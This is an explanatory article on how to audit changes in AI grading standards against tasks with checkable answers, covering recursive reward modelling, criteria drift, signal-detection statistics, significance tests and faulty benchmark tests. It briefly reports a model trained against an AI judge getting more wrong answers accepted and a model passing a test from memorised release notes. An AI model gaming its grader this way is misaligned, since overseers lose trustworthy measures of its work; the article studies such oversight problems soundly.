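# Testing changed evaluation standards against tasks with checkable answers

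## Why grading standards change and what an outside check can settle

In work on artificial intelligence, an evaluation standard is whatever a grader, either a person or another AI model, rewards and penalises in a system's answers. It may be written down as a rubric, which is a list of criteria, or exist only as a habit of judgement. Developers grade AI output to compare systems and also to train them, since a system that earns high grades for a kind of answer learns to give more of it. Standards change as people revise theirs after reading more output, and as AI graders learn theirs from earlier people and models. Anyone who relies on the grades needs to know whether these changes made the grading better or worse. One way to find out is to try both versions of the standard on answers whose correctness somebody has already established by other means, such as proofs, programs with tests,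 and forecasts about events that have since happened.

### A chain of graders

The idea of using one generation of AI systems to help grade the next comes from research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that behave as their users intend. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, started from a simpler method. A user gives feedback on what an AI agent has done, and a separate reward model learns to predict that feedback. The agent then trains by trial and error to score well with the reward model. The reward model is a grader whose standard nobody has written down. The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. It stops working when an unaided person cannot judge the result, as with machine code, a folded protein or the slow effects of a new gene on an ecosystem.

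Their remedy, recursive reward modelling, applies the method to the grading itself. The first agent, A₁, trains on the user's unaided feedback. At each later step *k*, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate the results on which Aₖ trains. Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the spelling, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the assistant also learns them through reward modelling. In another example, one agent writes research papers and another checks whether the experiments were sound and accurately reported. A commenter on the announcement, *New safety research agenda*, pointed out that Paul Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively.

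As *k* grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to automated systems. Omissions also matter more. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the result, the next agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They left open whether errors accumulate along the chain or whether training can dampen them. If the errors stay bounded, the case for the whole chain would resemble a proof by induction, but they could not supply the induction step.

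In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario with higher stakes, in which Agent N works with human researchers to assemble the evidence that Agent N+1 is safe to deploy. Agent N+1 then joins the workforce that assesses its own successor. They expect the agents will eventually devise the metrics as well as optimise against them. A flaw in one metric would then affect all later research that optimises against it.

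### Criteria drift

A person's standards also change within a single sitting. The best-known account is *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for the output of large language models. The researchers recruited nine practitioners through Twitter, including software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, all of whom had built products on language models. Each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then gave a short interview.

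The task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, with a sentence describing each entity and no hashtags. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the answers. EvalGen used GPT-4 to propose criteria, which the participants could edit, and to turn each criterion into several candidate checks, some in Python and some as instructions to a grading model. Meanwhile the participants marked answers good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks. It measured the match by the formula

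alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F)),

where C is the share of bad answers that the checks catch and F is the share of good answers that they wrongly fail. "Bad" and "good" here mean whatever the participant marked. The formula therefore takes the person's grades as the truth, and a mistake in those grades does not lower the score.

Participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they discovered their criteria by grading, so their standards changed as they graded. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing types of bad answers they had not foreseen, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first failed any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another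 noticed that some answers reproduced a hashtag ("#Nike") while others gave only the name ("Nike"), and began to doubt the purpose of the hashtag rule. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with grades already given.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had practised for longer than 40 minutes. Participants adapted the criteria to the behaviour of the answers in front of them, so new answers would bring new revisions. Shankar and colleagues compare this to courts, whose criteria never fully settle because new cases keep arriving, and to teachers who rewrite a marking scheme once they see which errors are common. They conclude that it is "impossible" to fix the criteria completely before looking at output.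 Nine people in one session, with little time to repeat the process, are weak evidence for that claim. The weaker claim, that people cannot foresee every kind of bad answer, is hard to dispute and is enough to make some drift unavoidable. Later work on rubrics still builds on the finding, and *RubricCraft* (2026) names the EvalGen study as its closest precedent.

Evidence of change over weeks is less clear. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is firmer. The correlation between a person's two ratings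 of the same idea was about 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria showed no significant change, so if anything changed, it was how strictly they applied those criteria.

Even a doubtful shift of that size can change the result of a comparison. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first-round ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea eliminates the gain (−0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45). Because that interval includes a modest real improvement, the study supports including a repeated item more strongly than it supports concluding that the tuning failed.

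### Three readings of a changed standard

The relaxed rule about proper nouns has three possible interpretations. Perhaps "all" was a clumsy criterion that failed useful answers and "most" tracks a good answer more closely, in which case the change is a refinement that brings verdicts closer to the truth. Or perhaps the model made the same mistake so often that the graders got used to it and lowered the standard to match its output, in which case the change is a corruption that takes verdicts further from the truth. Or the graders may simply have come to prefer fuller lists, a change of taste that is neither a refinement nor a corruption. Two other participants in the EvalGen study differed in taste in this way, one preferring "Nike" and the other content with "Nike Shoes". The study can't show which interpretation is right for the proper-noun rule, because its only measure of a good answer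 was the participants' own grades.

A grader's standards can become corrupted without the grader feeling any lapse. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators of language-model answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also collapsed detailed criteria into a few overall impressions. The tendency was present in all three rounds, so the study is evidence of how a standard can go wrong but doesn't measure a decline. It does identify length and fluency as features to watch, since they let errors pass unnoticed.

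Comparing the old and new rubrics also cannot settle whether the grading standard has changed, because a grader may not follow its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, with candidate responses from the models Gemma and LLaMA. The researchers kept each conversation and response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed in 16.8 per cent of pairs for Gemma and 32.2 per cent for LLaMA. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some of the failures may come from badly written reversals, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Even so, revising a rubric can leave the standard a judge applies largely unchanged, so that standard has to be inferred from the judge's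 verdicts.

### Why agreement among graders cannot decide

The usual check on grading is to see whether several graders agree. Agreement measures how alike the graders are, so a change they all share doesn't affect it, whether the change is good or bad. If ten graders of one generation have all come to treat a long list of references as a mark of quality, they will agree on nearly every answer. They would agree just as well if all ten had learned to open the references and check them.

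Graders of the same generation can be alike for many reasons. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, training data and training processes among AI agents, and shared biases among human reviewers. Agents trained against the same reward model also inherit the same errors from it. Ten verdicts from such graders carry much less information than ten independent ones. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for a risk that arises when models grade models and further models grade those grades: the models may become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement or from the facts of the task. A shared preference for fluency over accuracy could then grow with each layer of grading.

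Evaluators who agree on a score may not share a standard. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators sometimes gave identical scores for different reasons. Comparing old graders with new ones helps only a little more, because disagreement shows that the standard has changed but not whether it has improved or worsened. Asking the new graders whether their standard is better relies on the judgement in doubt.

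### Checkable, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

To break the circle, we need a fact that does not depend on any of the graders. A checkable task supplies one, because someone can test the result without relying on the grader's opinion. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts a list, someone can run the program and see whether it returns the list in order. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "crisp" and add that experts reliably agree on the correct answers, but for judging a standard, being able to test the result matters more than expert agreement.

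A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper's findings imply, lacks clear criteria for success, and competent people may disagree about the result. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they recognise pictures of buses easily, though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus.

The troublesome cases form a narrower class, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and on Bowkis and colleagues' account it took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to overturn the idea. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have exposed the mistake, since adding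 judges tends to cancel random errors but not errors that all the judges share. Today, Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the task of judging from indirect evidence whether a new AI system is safe, where a mistake may come to light only after deployment.

The tasks for which people most want trustworthy graders often have no answer key. In some cases the answer could be observed, but nobody should run the test. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) framed the supervision of AI as sorting right from wrong without access to the correct labels. He noted that one can run code to see what happens, but he did not want to run the equivalent test to find out whether an agent's actions would harm a person. His later essay *Alignment is not solved* raises the possibility that fuzzy tasks, such as applying research taste, will become the bottleneck in automating alignment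 research.

### The audit and its two questions

The audit starts with a set of answers to checkable tasks and a record of which answers are right, made independently of both standards. Graders apply the old and new standards to the same answers without seeing the record. The auditors then compare both sets of verdicts with the record.

Leike described an experiment from his time at OpenAI that had the same basic design. People judged model-written programs that tests had already sorted into passing and failing. They could not run the code or write their own tests. The researchers varied whether people had help from a model that pointed out bugs, but kept the grading standard the same. Accuracy was higher on average with the help, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance.

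The first question about a changed standard is whether the new version predicts correctness better than the old one. Answering it requires statistics that measure how well each version separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how strict its pass mark is. Better prediction points to refinement and worse prediction to corruption. No difference fits a change of taste, but it equally fits a change that matters only on tasks the audit left out. The second question is therefore whether a result on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones, where no record exists to compare with. The proper-noun rule has both a checkable part and a fuzzy part. Anyone can look up whether an entity is a proper noun, so an audit could show whether the graders still spotted the wrong entities after they relaxed the rule. The fuzzy part is whether a list with one wrong entity in three deserves a pass,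 which depends on what the list is for.

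## How to compare an old and a new standard on the same answers

Suppose a team uses an AI grader to accept or reject AI-written programs and has rewritten the grader's rubric. The team wants to know whether the new rubric accepts more of the working programs and fewer of the broken ones than the old rubric did. Some of the programs have tests, so the team can find out which of those work. The comparison takes five steps, and their order matters because several mistakes that would spoil the result can happen before any statistics are calculated.

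### The procedure

The auditors first freeze both standards, before anyone sees the labels that record whether each answer in the audit is right. With an AI grader, this means saving the rubric's wording, the model version, its settings and the passing score. The settings are part of the standard because they affect the grades. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested a system in which one model writes a rubric for a programming task and a second model scores proposed code changes (patches) from 0 to 1. Raising the second model's reasoning effort from none to medium moved the average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of 400 patches. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected both how well three models told correct from incorrect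 answers and how cautious they were.

A team can't save a human grader's old standard in the same way. The only record of it is the verdicts the grader gave at the time. A team that expects its graders' standards to drift therefore has to collect their verdicts on some checkable answers early and keep them.

Next, the auditors draw new answers from the models whose work the team now grades. Old answers may have shaped the revision, and they may be easier to grade than current ones. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that an unchanged AI judge accepted a growing share of a model's wrong answers as the model was trained to score well with it. The sample needs plenty of both right and wrong answers. If the models are right 95 per cent of the time, 200 answers will include only about ten wrong ones, too few to estimate reliably how often either standard accepts a mistake.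 The auditors can add wrong answers if they correct for this when they estimate accuracy in ordinary use.

A fixed set of old answers can still show whether the standard has changed at all. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor for teams whose AI judge is run by another company and so may change without notice. The judge regularly regrades a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Since the answers stay the same, a lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge and not from the product under evaluation. When Li replaced one version of the judge with another, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. However, the labels were human ratings, so the monitor measures whether the judge moves towards or away from people's opinions, which may be wrong.

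The third step is to establish the labels and hide them. In the team's case, someone runs the tests and stores the results where neither the graders nor the people who wrote the rubric can read them. Zhou's audit similarly used a check on the final answer that the judge never saw and that was not used in training. If people have to establish the labels by hand, they should not know which version of the system produced an answer or how it scored under either standard. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a student who compares two versions of a feedback tool. The AI judge finds no difference. The student then grades 15 outputs from each version without knowing which is which, and uses the grades to correct the judge's length bias. After the correction, the new version scores higher.

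The auditors then have every answer graded under both standards. An AI grader should start afresh each time, so that its first verdict does not influence its second. Repeating the grading also helps, since the same grader may give a different verdict on the same answer. Over five runs with fixed rubrics, Gerek and colleagues' judge was inconsistent on 4.8 per cent of its verdicts on individual criteria. When the model that wrote the rubric wrote a new one for the same task, the scores varied about four times as much as when the judge regraded with the same rubric. If a standard includes writing rubrics, the auditors need to repeat that step too.

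Finally, the auditors compare the two standards' verdicts on each labeled answer. Answers on which the verdicts agree give no reason to prefer either standard, so the comparison depends on those where they differ. Using the same answers also ensures that neither standard gets an easier batch. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions it would take to tell apart the models in each of 40 pairs from a public leaderboard. At the median, the usual formula for separate samples gave about 2.15 times as many questions as the formula for paired samples.

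### Separating the rubric from the grader

A new rubric often arrives together with a new model to apply it. If accuracy then rises from 75 to 85 per cent, the criteria may have improved, or the new model may simply be better at finding bugs. The auditors can find out by having both the old and the new grader apply both the old and the new rubric, which gives four combinations. Suppose the accuracies are these:

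| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 75% | 84% |
| New rubric | 76% | 85% |

Changing the rubric adds one point with either grader, while changing the grader adds nine points with either rubric, so nearly all the improvement comes from the more capable grader. If the 76 and the 84 were swapped, nearly all of it would come from the new rubric. If both mixed combinations stayed at 75 per cent and only the new grader with the new rubric reached 85, the new rubric would help, but only with a grader able to apply it. This might happen if a criterion requires tracing a program's execution in detail. The same subtractions work for the other measures described below.

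A standard cannot be separated from its grader if the grader learned it from examples and nobody has written it down. There is no rubric to give to another grader, so the audit can compare only whole graders.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested these choices on a larger scale, using every combination of three levels of detail in the instructions, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models. Each of the 60 resulting judges graded the same 600 answers to difficult questions. Changing only the instructions altered accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points. Changing the model altered it by 1.2 points, or by 12.7 points on the 47 answers that divided the judges most. A team that changed both at once and attributed the difference in accuracy to the instructions would probably have been wrong.

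These figures are weaker evidence about graders that work without an answer key, because every judge in the study could see the correct answer. Average accuracy was 96.5 per cent, which left little room for improvement. The labels were also not independent of the judges. For the 553 answers on which at least 90 per cent of the combinations agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

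### Strictness and discrimination

Two rates describe a set of accept-or-reject verdicts. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the standard accepts. The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A stricter pass mark lowers both. Accuracy combines the two rates into one number, so it can hide what has changed.

Suppose the audit has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and that the team is considering three revisions of its old standard:

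| Standard | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 30 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| A | 65 | 15 | 75% | 1.42 | 0.33 |
| B | 85 | 15 | 85% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| C | 85 | 55 | 65% | 0.91 | −0.58 |

The last two columns come from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. In this theory, each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is right. Right answers tend to give more evidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the grader accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. The distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread, is the sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups is the criterion, c. The word "criterion" here means a pass mark and has nothing to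 do with the criteria in a rubric. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. For the old standard, d′ is therefore z(0.8) − z(0.3), or about 1.37. A d′ of zero means the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If a hit is defined as accepting a right answer, c is positive for a strict grader and negative for a lenient one.

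Standard A rejects 15 more wrong answers than the old standard, but also 15 more right ones. Its d′ is 0.05 higher, which is negligible because the sampling error on a d′ from 100 right and 100 wrong answers is around 0.2. Standard A is the old standard with a higher pass mark. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw this kind of change when they gave their judges more detailed instructions. Accuracy hardly changed, but accepted wrong answers fell from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent of the judges' errors. In the example, they fall from 60 per cent of errors under the old standard to 30 per cent under A.

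Standard B accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the old standard. Changing the pass mark alone could not do both, so B is a refinement. Standard C is a corruption because it accepts five more right answers but also 25 more wrong ones, and its d′ is a third lower.

Accuracy would not always have shown the problem with C. The figures in the table assume equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 90 per cent of the models' answers were right, the old standard would have an accuracy of 79 per cent and C 81 per cent, because C does slightly better on right answers, and the wrong answers, on which it does much worse, would be rare. Standard A would drop to 67 per cent. The hit rate, the false-acceptance rate, d′ and c don't depend on the proportion of right answers, as long as the right and wrong answers are as hard to grade as before.

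A change in strictness can still matter a great deal. Whether A is preferable to the old standard depends on how harmful it is to accept a broken program compared with rejecting a working one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works out this trade-off for five AI graders that checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same but varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its checks. The graders rejected 39 per cent of the correct recommendations when the assistant gave no account of its checks, and 60 per cent when it gave a detailed one. They already caught nearly every error without the account, so the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

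In the same experiment, accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Chen and colleagues conclude that the graders had become more suspicious but were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. The remedy would be to adjust their pass mark, whereas a fall in d′ would call for a better grader. Readers should treat the exact values of d′ with some caution, because the graders caught between 99 and 100 per cent of the errors, and at exactly 100 per cent the formula gives infinity unless the researcher applies a correction, as Chen and colleagues did. Readers should also check how a study defines a hit. Here it means rejecting a bad recommendation, and defining it as accepting a good one would leave d′ the same but reverse the sign of c.

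The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for right and wrong answers. If it isn't, moving the pass mark alone will change d′, and one pair of rates per standard isn't enough to detect the problem. If the grader gives scores as well as verdicts, the auditors can run a more direct test. They raise the old standard's pass mark until it accepts only 15 of the wrong answers, as A and B do, and count the right answers it still accepts. If the spreads are equal, the count should be about 63, close to A's 65 and far below B's 85.

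### Scores and probabilities

Scores also make it possible to compare standards without a pass mark. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every right answer outscores every wrong one. Gerek and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each of 400 programming tasks, because scores from different rubrics are not comparable. The average was 0.826, but the scores ranked every right patch above every wrong one on 27 per cent of the tasks and did no better than chance on 9 per cent.

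AUROC works poorly when the only verdicts are "accept" and "reject", because so many answers tie. It then reduces to (1 + H − F) / 2, which is 0.75 for both the old standard and A. When half the answers in the sample are correct, this equals the accuracy.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. A grader that gives every right answer 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.5 has a perfect AUROC, though its scores are nearly useless as probabilities. If a score of 0.8 is supposed to mean an 80 per cent chance that the answer is right, the auditors need to measure calibration too.

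The usual measure for this purpose is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a grader that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25. The eight small models that Afrin and Shihab used as their main judges averaged 0.414 before any correction, which is worse than giving 0.5 every time.

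The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a change in the score alone doesn't show which of them changed. Cacioli similarly criticizes expected calibration error, a common calibration measure, for mixing the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a general tendency to be confident. If a new standard has a better Brier score but the same AUROC, its stated confidence is more accurate, but it ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than the old one.

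### Whether the difference could be chance

Standard B got 170 of the 200 answers right and the old standard got 150. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a difference. It considers only the answers that one standard graded correctly and the other did not. Suppose B corrected 32 of the old standard's verdicts and spoiled 12 that had been correct. If the standards were equally accurate, each of these 44 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

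(corrected − spoiled)² / (corrected + spoiled) = (32 − 12)² / 44 ≈ 9.1.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 9.1 or more about three times in 1,000. The 95 per cent interval for the gain in accuracy is roughly 4 to 16 points.

The same gain of 20 answers is more convincing when fewer verdicts changed. If B had corrected 20 verdicts and spoiled none, the statistic would be 20. If the two standards had no mistakes in common, B would have corrected 50 verdicts and spoiled 30, and the statistic would be 5.

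The test has several versions. *LLMAdBench* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 8.2 for B. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calculates the coin-toss probability exactly, which is safer when few verdicts differ. For B, the exact probability is about 0.004. The choice seldom matters, but Kotawala found a pair of models on a 10,042-question benchmark for which one version gave a probability of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, on either side of the conventional limit of 0.05. Auditors should therefore choose the version before they see the results.

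McNemar's test compares accuracy, so it can miss a change in strictness. If a new standard differs from the old one only by rejecting 30 more answers, 15 wrong and 15 right, it corrects 15 verdicts and makes 15 correct ones wrong, so the statistic is zero. Applying the test separately to the right and the wrong answers reveals the change, because all 15 verdicts that changed in each group went from accept to reject.

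### What invalidates the result

The easiest mistake is to revise the standard while looking at the audit labels. Suppose a team looks up which programs its draft rubric misjudged, adds a criterion for each failure, and then reports the revised rubric's accuracy on the same programs. The new criteria will fit those programs, including their accidental features, and may be useless for others. The remedy is to revise the standard using one set of answers and audit it on another. Afrin and Shihab did something similar when they tested methods for correcting judges' stated probabilities. They froze the questions, answers and prompts before fitting any correction, and their analysis script checks that no label used to make a prediction is also used to evaluate it.

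If an overlap has already happened, the audit report should show the results for the affected answers separately. Gerek and colleagues had used the test results from 85 of their 500 tasks to tune the instructions for writing rubrics. They reported an AUROC of 0.838 on the other 415 tasks and 0.760 on the 85. Tuning would normally make the score on the 85 look better, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated their result. Those tasks may have been harder.

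A team that tries many revisions on one audit set and reports the best tends to overstate that revision's gain. Each revision's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus or minus some luck, and choosing the highest score favours the lucky ones. Suppose four revisions are exactly as accurate as the old standard, and each differs from it on 22 per cent of 200 answers, as B does. Luck would typically move each measured gain by about 3.3 points. If the revisions' luck were independent, the best of the four would seem to gain 3.4 points on average, and the best of 16 nearly 6. Revisions of one rubric tend to share some luck, so the real figures would be somewhat smaller.

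Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores in AI systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four versions, and the system kept the best one if it outscored the current version on a small set of questions. The instructions were for answering questions rather than grading, but the method of selection is the same. When the same 16 questions were used in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang note that McNemar's test loses its guarantee here because it assumes a single candidate, chosen in advance and tested on fresh questions.

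Reusing audit answers can mislead even a team that tests one revision at a time, because if the first audit result influences the second revision, that revision already contains some information about the answers. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to use one reserved set many times by limiting what the analyst learns from it. The analyst develops an idea on separate data, then checks it against the reserved set. If the result holds up, the analyst learns only that it does. Otherwise, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. A simpler method is to keep a final set of answers that nobody uses until the team has chosen its revision. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 unused questions were enough to remove the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

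Leaked answers cause a different kind of error. The grader's model may have been trained on the solutions, and this is more likely for a newer model because its training data is usually more recent. The leak then favours the new standard, and in the four-way comparison it would appear mainly as an advantage of the new grader, whichever rubric it used. Leakage was a risk for Gerek and colleagues because the model that wrote their rubrics was trained after all the tasks had become public. They removed the version history from each code repository so that the model could not look up the official fix. They also measured AUROC separately for correct patches that resembled the official fix (0.872) and correct patches that did not (0.763). The rubrics could therefore recognise correct patches that differed from the official fix, although the gap might partly reflect the model's memory of the official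 fixes. It might equally reflect rubrics that favour the most obvious solution.

The last common failure is having too few verdicts that differ. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares AI and human judges on sets of at most eight audio clips. In some comparisons, the judges differed on only five clips, and all five favoured the same side. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16 (a probability of 0.0625), so even this unanimous result misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, though six out of six would meet it.

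Auditors can estimate in advance how many answers they need. Kotawala gives a formula for a test that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent level:

N = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference in accuracy and q is the share of answers that one standard grades correctly and the other does not. For a gain of 10 points with q at 22 per cent, as with B, the formula gives about 165 answers, so the 200 in the example are enough. Detecting a gain of 5 points with the same q would take about 680. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that its own comparison of grading methods, on 400 items, needed roughly 40 to 50 differing verdicts. All these figures assume that the labels are correct and the answers independent. Ten solutions to one programming problem carry less information than single solutions to ten problems, and forecasts that depend on the same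 event have the same weakness.

A result that misses the limit does not show whether the standards differ. Auditors can collect more answers, but testing again after every few creates many chances for a false alarm. Li applied a common monitoring test in this way, at the 5 per cent level, to streams of grades in which nothing had changed, and the test falsely signalled a change in 75 per cent of them. Auditors should either fix the number of answers beforehand or use a test designed for repeated checking.

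## How reliable the answer keys, tests and proof checkers are

The calculations for comparing two standards treat every label as correct. But each label comes from a check, which usually establishes something narrower than that the answer is right. Passing a unit test shows that a program gives the expected output on the chosen inputs, but not how it behaves on others or whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. An answer key shows whether a final answer matches the recorded one, however the person or model reached it. A proof checker shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement may differ from the intended problem. Even the outcome of a forecast settles only the question as its author worded it.

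### Software tests

Much of the evidence about tests concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch passes if it makes the tests for the fix succeed and breaks none of the tests that already succeeded. The tests for the fix come from the same code submission as the official patch, so whoever wrote them had one solution in mind.

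In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

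In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a working patch that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description mentions a single bug in a function for modular roots, but the tests cover three bugs because the official patch fixed three. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

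The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 16 per cent, but the audit did not examine them. OpenAI's choice of tasks also affects which faults it could find. Tests that reject good patches make models fail, so tasks with such tests tend to be selected, whereas a task with tests so lax that o3 always passed would have been left out.

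OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. Engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Both counts treat the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, since neither review covered them.

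This second audit did look for lax tests. The engineers named them as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1 per cent. Subtracting those tasks leaves roughly 25 per cent with other faults by the engineers' count and 23 per cent by the agents'. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks are unsolvable, counting ambiguous tasks and tests that are too narrow. The two audits may therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

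When standards are compared, tests that are too strict penalise a standard for accepting good patches, and tests that are too lax penalise it for rejecting bad ones. Faulty tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that was not in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An AI grader with the same memory could favour patches that use the expected names, and so agree with the tests more often without being any better at recognising working code.

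### Answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model submits a short Python function that returns its final answer. The score depends only on whether that answer is correct, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer passes. If a new standard rejects such arguments and the old one covers only the final answer, an audit against the answer key will count the new standard's rejections as mistakes.

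The key may also be wrong. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had a fatally ambiguous statement or a fault in the key or scoring script, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

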